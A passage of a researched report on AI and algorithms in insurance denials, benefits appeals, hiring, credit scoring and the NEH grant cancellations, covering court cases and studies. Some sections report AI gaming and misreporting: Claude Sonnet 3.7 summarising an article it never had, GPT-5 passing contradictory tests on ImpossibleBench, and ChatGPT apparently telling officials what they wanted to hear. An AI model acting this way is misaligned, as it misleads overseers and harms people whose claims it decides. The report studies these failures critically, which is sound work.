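Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in March 2025 (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). He held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courts often defer to a plan administrator's reading of the plan, but he found Cigna's reading unreasonable even with that deference. He also let a claim proceed under a California law that reserves such denials for licensed clinicians, reasoning that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds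 on a request could not oversee the software.

The judge was ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss, so he had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true. In a 2025 note to clients, the law firm Reed Smith argues that he still effectively decided the merits of the main claim and that a different outcome is unlikely. That seems right about the meaning of the plan, which new evidence is unlikely to change. But the parties still dispute what the doctors did, and Cigna says the evidence will support its account.

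In the same order, the court dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to coverage. A patient could therefore show that Cigna used the wrong process without showing that it owed the money. The remaining legal claims could instead lead the court to order Cigna to change how it reviews insurance claims.

Three of the six patients lacked standing on those claims because there was no record of PxDx denial letters to them. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial generates a separate letter and that the company had none for these three. The patients argued that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of the program, but they had no evidence. Patients in this position have to rely largely on the insurer's records to show how it reviewed their claims.

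The case had not reached trial by August 2026. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the patients file their request to represent a wider class by 29 October 2026. The trial remained set for 30 November 2027. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut, and the parties are coordinating evidence between the two cases.

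### Nevada's unemployment appeals

When someone in Nevada appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. The state's employment department commissioned a language model tool from Google to draft the ruling from the hearing record. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool also reviews the case documents and checks the relevant state law. The referee must approve the draft before it takes effect. In early 2026 the department was preparing to introduce the tool within weeks.

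Officials initially expected the project to cut the time for a ruling from about three hours to five minutes. According to the department's later figures, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours without the tool, depending on the complexity of the case. With the tool, drafting takes five minutes, but human review can add 10 to 30 minutes.

By those figures, a three-hour ruling would take 15 to 35 minutes, while a ruling that a referee could have written in ten minutes would take longer than before. Most of the time saved would come from complex cases, where the referee also has the most to check. To get the full reduction to five minutes, the department would have to give up the review. It is under less pressure to do so now that the large backlog of appeals from the pandemic has subsided.

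The contract, which state officials approved in August 2024, requires the tool to make decisions that state workers judge correct 90% of the time. The department wants the actual rate to be somewhat higher. A tool that just met the requirement would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. If referees caught 80 of them, 20 wrong rulings would still go out. The requirement covers only the tool's decisions, and the accuracy of the final rulings also depends on how many errors the referees catch.

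When the department tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law, and it did not gather information from all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, said that staff had fixed both problems, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking "a lot longer than we thought". The state had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million total cost.

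A referee can catch a wrong citation by looking up the law. A document the tool missed is harder to notice because the draft may read well without it. Suppose a worker says she left her job because her employer cut her hours, and the payslips that prove the cut are in an attachment the tool missed. The tool might write a draft finding that she left voluntarily, with a clear legal explanation. To correct it, the referee would have to remember the payslips from the hearing or go back to the attachment.

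Sewell defends the tool by saying that it does not make the final decision and that people review everything it produces. Two state workers take part in the process. He also argues that accuracy matters to the department because eligible people should receive their benefits and its rulings may end up in court. The state keeps the data within the continental United States and controls the encryption keys. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and considered the platform secure, but he worried that reviewers might trust the drafts too much and that the model might be biased or invent facts. Dina Neal, a state senator, objects that the tool can be used on people's appeals without their consent.

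Nevada's referees have an important advantage over Cigna's medical directors because they have heard the witnesses and seen the evidence before they read the draft, so they may already have a view of the case. This advantage would shrink if drafts arrived weeks after the hearing, or if the department let someone else sign them.

Familiarity could also weaken the check. Skip Daly, another state senator, warned that people get used to such a tool and then get comfortable with it. Better accuracy could make this worse, because a referee who finds a mistake in one draft out of a hundred, rather than one out of ten, may stop looking. The department could measure the problem by occasionally giving referees a draft with a known error and recording how many correct it before the ruling goes out.

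### How people follow biased recommendations

An experiment on hiring measured more directly how recommendations affect the people who make the final choice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each of the 1,526 completed tasks, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview.

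The researchers used résumés of similar quality, all from male candidates, and signalled race through names and memberships of organisations such as student associations. Each participant compared White candidates with either Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates. Participants did one task without recommendations, one with neutral recommendations, and two with recommendations that favoured one group, either moderately then severely or the reverse.

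To control the bias, the researchers simulated the recommendations instead of using a language model. They based the moderate version on the preferences of three language models in a separate résumé-screening test. For high-status jobs, for example, the moderate recommendations favoured White over Black candidates 83.5% of the time on average. In the severe version, every recommendation favoured the same group. Other participants saw the same biases in reverse.

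Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they chose the favoured group up to 90% of the time. HR Dive reports that participants' choices were as biased as the moderately biased recommendations and only slightly less biased than the severely biased ones. Participants followed the recommendations whichever group these favoured, so their existing prejudices can't alone explain the result.

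These findings don't quite meet the earlier definition of automation bias, because the résumés did not contradict the recommendations. The candidates were about equally qualified, so a participant who accepted a recommendation was not choosing a clearly worse applicant. The experiment shows how people behave when they have little reason to prefer one candidate, which is common in hiring, but not how often they would accept software's recommendation despite strong evidence against it. The jobs were also hypothetical, and a recruiter who has to work with the person she hires may take more care.

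The experiment still shows a serious weakness in reviewing one file at a time. As with the loan files described earlier, each choice looks defensible on its own, so a recruiter could read every résumé properly and approve a biased set of recommendations without making an obvious mistake on any of them. To detect the bias, the employer would have to examine the results as a whole or run a paired-application test.

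Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop do not adequately address this problem. The experiment supports that argument on bias. Human review may still catch other errors, such as a tool confusing two applicants or overlooking a required licence, because those errors show up in a single applicant's file.

### What might make review more effective

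Wilson and colleagues also tested a possible remedy. Before screening the résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, which measured how quickly they paired race with social status. Employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking the test first increased selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status by up to 13%. This is encouraging, but the test may not have made participants examine the recommendations more carefully, and it may have little effect on a recruiter who took it months earlier.

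Participants who had worked in hiring or used AI before were not measurably better at resisting the recommendations. Participants' opinions of the recommendations affected their decisions, but even those who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant followed the bias in some conditions. Employers therefore can't assume that sceptical staff will decide independently.

Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, mostly on difficult tasks, and others in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. An explanation that cites page 31 of a hospital file gives the reviewer something to check, unlike a fluent paragraph about why the patient can recover at home.

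A more promising approach is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. In Nevada, the referee could write down the main findings straight after the hearing and compare them with the draft later. This would take time, but it would create a record of when and why the two differed. This approach would work badly for PxDx, where the medical directors had little information to base their own judgement on.

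Managers can also make it easier for reviewers to disagree with a recommendation. If a recruiter has to explain why she rejected a recommendation but not why she accepted it, accepting will be quicker. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that difference. Managers who track how many files each reviewer completes should also track how many errors each one finds, because otherwise a reviewer who finds many will look slow.

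### When a score is itself the decision

In Europe, a dispute over credit scores led to a legal test that considers more than whether a human signed the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman called OQ in the court papers could not get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

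This left her with no one who could explain the refusal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. People facing such a decision are also entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The lender that made the decision did not have this information, and SCHUFA, which had it, said it made no decision. A German court asked whether the score itself could count as the decision.

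In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court was concerned that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as mere preparation, as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes. The court also relied on the German court's account that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

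SCHUFA could therefore be responsible for an automated decision even though someone else refused the loan. The law prohibits such decisions in principle but allows them in some cases, for example when a contract requires them, a national law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

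The ruling concerned a statistical score, not a language model, but the same reasoning could apply to a hiring company's "fit score" if employers nearly always rejected applicants with low scores. It would be harder to apply to a language model's summary, which has no obvious number for a lender or employer to follow. Yet a recruiter who reads only the summary may rely on it as heavily as on a score.

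The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, notes that the court accepted the German court's description of the lenders' reliance. In another case, the parties might dispute how strong the reliance was. A court would need evidence of what the staff read, how long they spent and what happened when they disagreed, because neither a high rejection rate nor a low override rate would prove that review was nominal.

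## Systems tuned to cost and speed targets

Both organisations and language models can introduce specification gaming into consequential decisions. An insurer can judge its staff by an easily measured number, such as how closely patients' stays match a forecast, and the staff can hit that number while refusing care that patients need. A language model can also find its own way to satisfy a check without doing the work, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did when it summarised a missing article. Lawsuits and journalists have revealed much about insurers' targets, but nearly everything known about models' shortcuts comes from tests.

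### How nH Predict forecasts a nursing home stay

The best-documented dispute over targets concerns nH Predict, a predictive model made by naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage insurers. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020.

The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which opened the main lawsuit. It then estimates the care the patient will need, the length of the stay and a discharge date. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes much the same output and adds that the tool estimates how much the patient's functioning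 will improve, how much help she will need at home and whether she may have to return to hospital.

Suppose that patients like the woman with the broken hip stayed 14 days on average. A care coordinator can use that average to order equipment or arrange help at home before she leaves. But it is a poor limit on payment, because it includes people who may have been able to leave sooner because they had a spouse and a ground-floor bedroom at home. Past stays also depended partly on what insurers had agreed to pay for, so even a perfect forecast of how long similar patients stayed would not show how long they should have stayed.

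Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He spent about a month inactive in a nursing facility while the bones healed, then started physiotherapy. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 to 20 July, then stopped, saying more days in the facility were "not medically necessary". His estate alleges that the physiotherapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced mobility, and that UnitedHealth didn't review them. The company rejected his appeal, noting that he could feed himself and needed little help with washing. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*).

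### The 1 percent target

Reporters at STAT, a health news outlet, found that naviHealth had set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length nH Predict forecast. Employees told them that staff who departed from the forecasts could lose their jobs, according to *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary of its series for the Online Journalism Awards. The target margin was 3% in 2022 and 1% in 2023, according to Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care*.

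On a 14-day forecast, 1% is less than three and a half hours. Because the target was an overall one, a coordinator could presumably let some patients stay longer if others left sooner. For example, a coordinator with 20 patients, each forecast to stay 14 days, could overrun the 280-day total by 2.8 days. If one patient needs an extra week, the other 19 must together leave at least 4.2 days early for her to meet the target. She then has a reason to shorten their stays because someone else needed more time.

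A target like this also makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. If staff end stays on the predicted day, the predictions will match the stays almost perfectly. If naviHealth then adds those stays to its database, later forecasts will partly reflect the company's earlier coverage decisions.

If staff ended stays to meet the target, this was specification gaming by an institution, because the company used the forecast as a proxy for the right length of stay and measured how closely staff matched it. STAT's reporting is good evidence that the target existed and that employees felt pressure to meet it, but weaker evidence about any particular refusal. No court has yet ruled on the matter.

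### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. NaviHealth told the STAT reporters Ross and Herman the same, calling the tool a guide that helps it tell families and providers what assistance a patient may need. The company's lawyers gave its fullest account in a February 2026 memorandum. They wrote that NaviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, therapists and similar professionals, and about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. By their account, a coordinator can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who is unsure that a stay is still medically necessary refers it to a medical director, who applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's clinical information without relying on nH Predict.

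The same memorandum concedes that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs care, but says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. The dates matter because a patient can lose coverage at each review. If the forecast is 14 days, a coordinator might schedule a review for day 13 and refer the case to a physician, who ends the coverage. If the forecast is 21 days, the coordinator might not review the same patient until day 20. Even if the physician were careful and independent in both cases, the forecast would have changed the number of paid days the patient received.

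The tool would not count as having made that decision under the test set out at the start, because a person weighed the case independently. But it would have affected the result, and a rule based only on who signed the denial would not account for that effect.

There is also circumstantial evidence against UnitedHealth. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a 2024 Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing does not show that nH Predict caused the increase. NaviHealth also took over the reviews, with its own staff and procedures, so the rate could have risen without nH Predict's forecasts. Post-acute care also includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth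 does not use nH Predict.

### What the courts have decided

By April 2024, nine patients or their representatives had joined the suit, which they want to pursue on behalf of everyone UnitedHealth denied benefits using nH Predict. Medicare law normally requires patients to finish four levels of appeal before suing, and none of the nine had done so. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few patients who got close to the end so that no case ever reached a final decision.

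The judge then dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. The surviving two are for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make decisions about care, and the patients say software made those decisions. As in the Cigna case, the judge had to assume the allegations were true.

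In June 2025 the judge limited the contract claims to breaches of the plan documents. The case will therefore depend on who made the denials, and may never settle whether the forecasts were accurate. UnitedHealth could lose despite accurate forecasts, and it could win by showing that physicians made every denial, even if its targets led coordinators to refer patients too early.

UnitedHealth asked to begin with the narrower question of whether it had used nH Predict in place of physicians for the named patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and in March 2026 ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents, some dating back to 2017.

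| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care and documents on buying naviHealth for that work | General figures on the company's value, revenue and profit |
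| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on nH Predict, and government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

The staff records probably matter most here for specification gaming. If coordinators lost pay or got poor evaluations when their patients stayed longer than forecast, it would be hard to argue that the tool was only a planning aid. The patients' case would look much weaker if the evaluations never mentioned the forecasts. The judge did not decide whether the tool makes coverage decisions, calling that an argument about the merits for later in the case.

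UnitedHealth missed the first deadline for these documents, 30 March, and blamed the volume of records, as InsuranceNewsNet reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The company received a month's extension, and in May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota granted another in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

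In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers have since argued that members overpaid for their plans because they were promised a review by professionals and did not get one. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The magistrate judge allowed it to add that defence on 1 September 2026, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts.

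The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent the wider group and required the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The court may have since postponed those dates, because the September order told the parties to propose new ones and the Georgetown Litigation Tracker lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

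Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, published his account of the case later that month. The court documents support his main points, that the suit survived a serious attempt to dismiss it and that UnitedHealth has had to disclose internal information. They do not establish his claim that an algorithm determined that Lokken's rehabilitation was over, which the parties dispute.

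Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth's services and faces a similar suit. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* granted part of Humana's motion to dismiss and denied the rest. A lawyer for the patients writes in The Contrarian's *Pretending AI Tools Are Doctors Will Harm Millions on Medicare* that the UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna cases have all reached the stage of exchanging evidence. The same law firm brought the UnitedHealth and Humana suits, and they allege much the same thing, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

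### What the "90 percent error rate" measures

News reports about the case often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the original complaint, which alleges "upon information and belief" that patients win more than 90% of the time when they challenge a denial. Lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but can't yet prove. Even if the figure is right, it covers only the denials that patients appealed, which were roughly 0.2% of the total according to the complaint.

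Suppose UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials. At those rates, patients would appeal 200 and win 180. If every appeal reached the right result, 180 denials would be known errors, 20 would be known to be correct, and nobody would have checked the other 99,800. The error rate for all denials could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchecked denial was correct, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong. The 90% figure is therefore almost no help in estimating it.

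The same reasoning works for any appeal rate. If *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* is the share of those appeals that succeed, and *q* is the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong, the overall error rate is *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*. Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, the range of possible error rates is 1 − *a* wide, and a higher success rate on appeal does not narrow it.

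The complaint's 0.2% appeal rate is doubtful. Its footnote cites a KFF study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly cover people under 65, rather than Medicare Advantage plans. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, 60 times the rate in the complaint, and won more than 80% of the appeals.

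| Per 100,000 denials | Rates in the complaint | Medicare Advantage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 200 | About 12,000 |
| Reversed | 180 | About 9,600 |
| Never appealed | 99,800 | About 88,000 |
| Lowest possible error rate | 0.18% | About 9.6% |
| Highest possible error rate | 99.98% | About 97.6% |

At least one denial in eleven was wrong in the Medicare Advantage figures, assuming again that the appeals reached the right result. This is a serious error rate, and it doesn't depend on any guess about patients who never appealed. But the figures cover every insurer and every service that needs prior authorization, so they don't give separate error rates for nH Predict, UnitedHealth or nursing home stays.

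The appeal decisions may also have been wrong. If a hospital sends a missing note with its appeal, the insurer's first denial could have been reasonable given the file it had. Appeals can also wrongly uphold denials, as when Cigna rejected van Terheyden's first appeal over his blood test.

The 80% and 90% figures measure different things. The amended complaint, as the judge summarised it in 2025, alleges that patients overturn more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of preauthorization denials. In *AI in Healthcare*, the patients' lawyers at Clarkson Law Firm now give an overturn rate of about 80% for denials that reach an administrative law judge. The 2023 figure of more than 80% covers prior authorization appeals to all Medicare Advantage insurers. These figures can all be true, but only the last comes from data that insurers report to the government, and none is a model's error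 rate.

Measuring the model's own error would require comparing the days it forecast with the days patients needed. ACSH's *The AIgorithm That Said No* points out that there are no public statistics on the model's accuracy.

Estimating how many denials are wrong requires reviewing a random sample that includes denials nobody appealed. About 400 cases would give an estimate within roughly five percentage points. In a similar review published in 2022, the US health department's inspector general examined 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. This is much lower than the success rate on appeal, which is expected if patients with strong cases appeal more often. At that rate, the 3.2 million requests that insurers deny in a year would still include roughly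 400,000 that met the rules. The sample predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict by a few weeks, so it can't settle the argument about the tool, but a court or regulator could repeat the review on UnitedHealth's denials since then.

### Paying contractors from the savings

The federal government has built a cost incentive into its own pilot of AI review, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot brings prior authorization to some services in traditional Medicare, which has rarely required it. It began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run for six years. Private technology companies review requests for services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis.

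Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that its reviews avert, adjusted for quality. If the share were 15%, refusing a $10,000 procedure could earn the company $1,500, while approving it would add nothing to the savings. Averted waste is harder to measure than averted spending because someone has to decide whether the patient needed the procedure, and the company being paid makes that decision.

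The program has several safeguards. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's coverage rules, so software may not refuse one alone. Doctors can resubmit a refused request, and patients and providers keep their usual rights of appeal once Medicare denies a claim. A provider can skip prior authorization and have the claim reviewed after treatment, but then risks not being paid. Emergency care and services that would be dangerous to delay are exempt. The quality adjustments are meant to stop companies from profiting by refusing requests indiscriminately.

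The clinician rule depends on the quality of the clinicians' review, and the clinicians work for companies that earn more when spending falls. Medicare could cancel a company's reward for any refusal that was later reversed, but this would have the same weakness as relying on appeals, because the company would still profit when a doctor gave up or a patient decided to live with a painful knee. It would be better for Medicare to review a random sample of refusals itself and reduce the payment according to the errors it found.

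The program's first year ends on 31 December 2026, so no full-year results exist. Early press coverage has been unfavourable. Tahir's 2026 article describes errors and delays for patients and doctors. Such accounts are good evidence that the program has caused problems, but they can't show how often it refuses necessary care, or whether the problems come from the payment formula or the ordinary confusion of a new system. A fall in spending would not show whether the refusals were justified either, because refusing needed procedures also reduces spending.

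### Models that find their own shortcuts

nH Predict returns an estimate for a person to use. It has no task to finish and no way to fake finishing one. A language model working as an agent does. It may have to find a medical record, check it against the criteria, fill in a form and close the file, and it can skip or invent any of these steps if the form looks complete at the end.

Researchers measure this by giving a model a task in which it can cheat and recording how often it does. ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by putting the tests ahead of the instructions, so the method doesn't require guessing what the model intended. GPT-5 passed in 76% of attempts on one version of the benchmark, though the setting was extreme and newer models have since replaced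 GPT-5.

That rate can't be applied directly to insurance claims or loan applications. ImpossibleBench left the model no honest way to pass, but most claims may offer no reason to cheat because the records are available and the answer is clear. The risk is probably higher for files with missing records, which are common in claims and benefits work, especially if the system rewards closing them.

No public case shows a language model taking such a shortcut in a deployed claims, hiring, benefits or credit system. The nearest example is Nevada's tool for unemployment appeals, but nothing published suggests that its errors in testing came from exploiting a check or a target. It may have just worked badly. To call it specification gaming, an investigator would need evidence that the tool did well on its developers' measures by skipping work it was meant to do.

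The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because an applicant sees neither the completed file nor the agent's log. The organisation could look for shortcuts by removing a necessary document from some test files and counting how often the agent reports the gap and how often it invents an answer. It could then rerun the files without the instruction to close cases quickly. If invented answers became much rarer, the target would be at least part of the cause.

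## Models that give the answer the question invites

Sycophancy is better documented publicly than models' shortcuts are, because of one set of lawsuits. In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. For hundreds of them, the reason on file was a sentence ChatGPT wrote in reply to a leading question.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and teaching. Recipients sued, and the government had to hand over its spreadsheets and emails. The court record contains the prompt, the answers and testimony about what officials did with them. Outsiders know far less about any insurer's or employer's prompts.

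### How the grants were cancelled

Applications to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) normally go through expert panels, agency staff and a council of private citizens before the head of the agency decides. The agency very rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, could recall only a couple of cancellations in about twenty years, involving recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

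In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose term for efforts to include groups that institutions have shut out. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed every grant awarded since January 2021 and rated it high, medium or low for how far it promoted DEI or related causes. They marked a grant "N/A" if they did not think it promoted any of these.

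On 12 March two officials in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body Trump had set up in his executive office, and neither had experience running grant programs. Wolfson sent them the staff ratings the next day. Fox then looked for reasons to cancel the grants that staff had cleared. There were 1,162 of these, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by one group of plaintiffs.

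Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from the agency's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and merged them with the staff ratings. The council's list of court exhibits (ACLS, 2026) includes an email dated 17 March with the merged spreadsheet attached, so he had finished within five days of the first meeting.

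Nobody told Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants that his staff had marked N/A, calling them "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", but conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Over the next two days, Fox sent most of the cancellation letters from an email account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

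The letter that McMahon reproduces told recipients that the agency was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so a historian who received it had no way of knowing that a chatbot had classified her project. The 27 documents that the government first produced as its full record of the decision did not mention generative AI either. The evidence about ChatGPT emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which yielded about 3,700 more documents.

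### What ChatGPT wrote

Some of ChatGPT's answers make sense if DEI covers any project about a minority group. One grant was for a documentary on the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white militia killed Black citizens of a Louisiana town. ChatGPT counted it as DEI because the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights".

Other answers are much harder to follow. ChatGPT labelled a scholarly edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome as DEI because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It labelled a project to digitise Boston Pops concert recordings as DEI because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". It summarised a project on the history of how the plastics industry influenced city officials, then added "#DEI" without giving a reason.

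ChatGPT sometimes answered no. It answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, whose contributions the project would "uplift and recognize", and no for a West Texas program in which veterans and others would read war literature, on the ground that the program "focuses on veterans". McMahon uses the pair to show that ethnicity decided the answer. The pair is the closest thing in the case to a paired-application test, although the two descriptions also differed in other ways.

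### What the figure of 1,057 counts

The merged spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as DEI. That total includes the grants that NEH staff had rated high, medium or low, all of which Fox marked as DEI without asking ChatGPT about them. It is therefore a mistake to divide 1,057 by the 1,162 descriptions and conclude that ChatGPT answered yes 91% of the time. The judgment encourages this mistake by giving the figure after several pages of ChatGPT's rationales and describing the 1,057 grants as identified "in this manner".

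ChatGPT's own rate of yes answers can only be estimated roughly. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. If those were all the grants to which ChatGPT answered no, it answered yes to about 760 of the 1,162, or 65%. The remaining 300 or so of the 1,057 would then have come from the staff ratings. The 400 may not be the complete set, so counting the answers in Fox's spreadsheet, which is one of the exhibits, would be more reliable.

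Most of those 400 grants also lost their funding. DOGE presumed that a grant awarded under President Biden was wasteful unless it suited the new administration. Only about 40 grants kept their funding, including those for the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

This makes it less clear how much ChatGPT decided. Nobody at DOGE weighed these cases seriously, so under the test set out at the start, ChatGPT's role depends on whether a different answer would have changed the result. Judging by the unflagged grants, a "no" from ChatGPT would have given a grant only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving. A "yes" removed that chance, since Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. For most of the grants, then, ChatGPT probably supplied the reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway.

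### The judgment

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the recipients without a trial because she found no real dispute about the material facts. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, since the grants paid for private speech and the government had withdrawn them over the viewpoints it saw in them and their association with the Biden administration. She also held that the cancellations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. In addition, she found that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants, because Congress had given control over them to the agency's chairperson.

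The government argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon saw no distinction between them and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", since officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She compared the argument to a lawyer blaming AI for invented case citations. Fox had described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale. He had also defended some of the answers under oath, including the one about the Colfax documentary.

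The judgment depended on officials having cancelled a grant because they believed it had something to do with DEI. The judge did not need to determine why ChatGPT answered as it did, or whether it was right. The judgment is therefore strong evidence of what the officials did, but much weaker evidence about the model.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on the same grounds, but she did not order it to pay the money immediately. The National Endowment for the Humanities now has a web page about reinstating awards. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit is considering the equal protection question, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group. The council filed a separate appeal in August 2025 after McMahon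 dismissed some of its claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

### Was it sycophancy?

McMahon suggested an explanation in passing, writing that it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from DOGE's repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and had supplied them. The plastics answer fits this explanation well, because the model gave the label without an argument for it.

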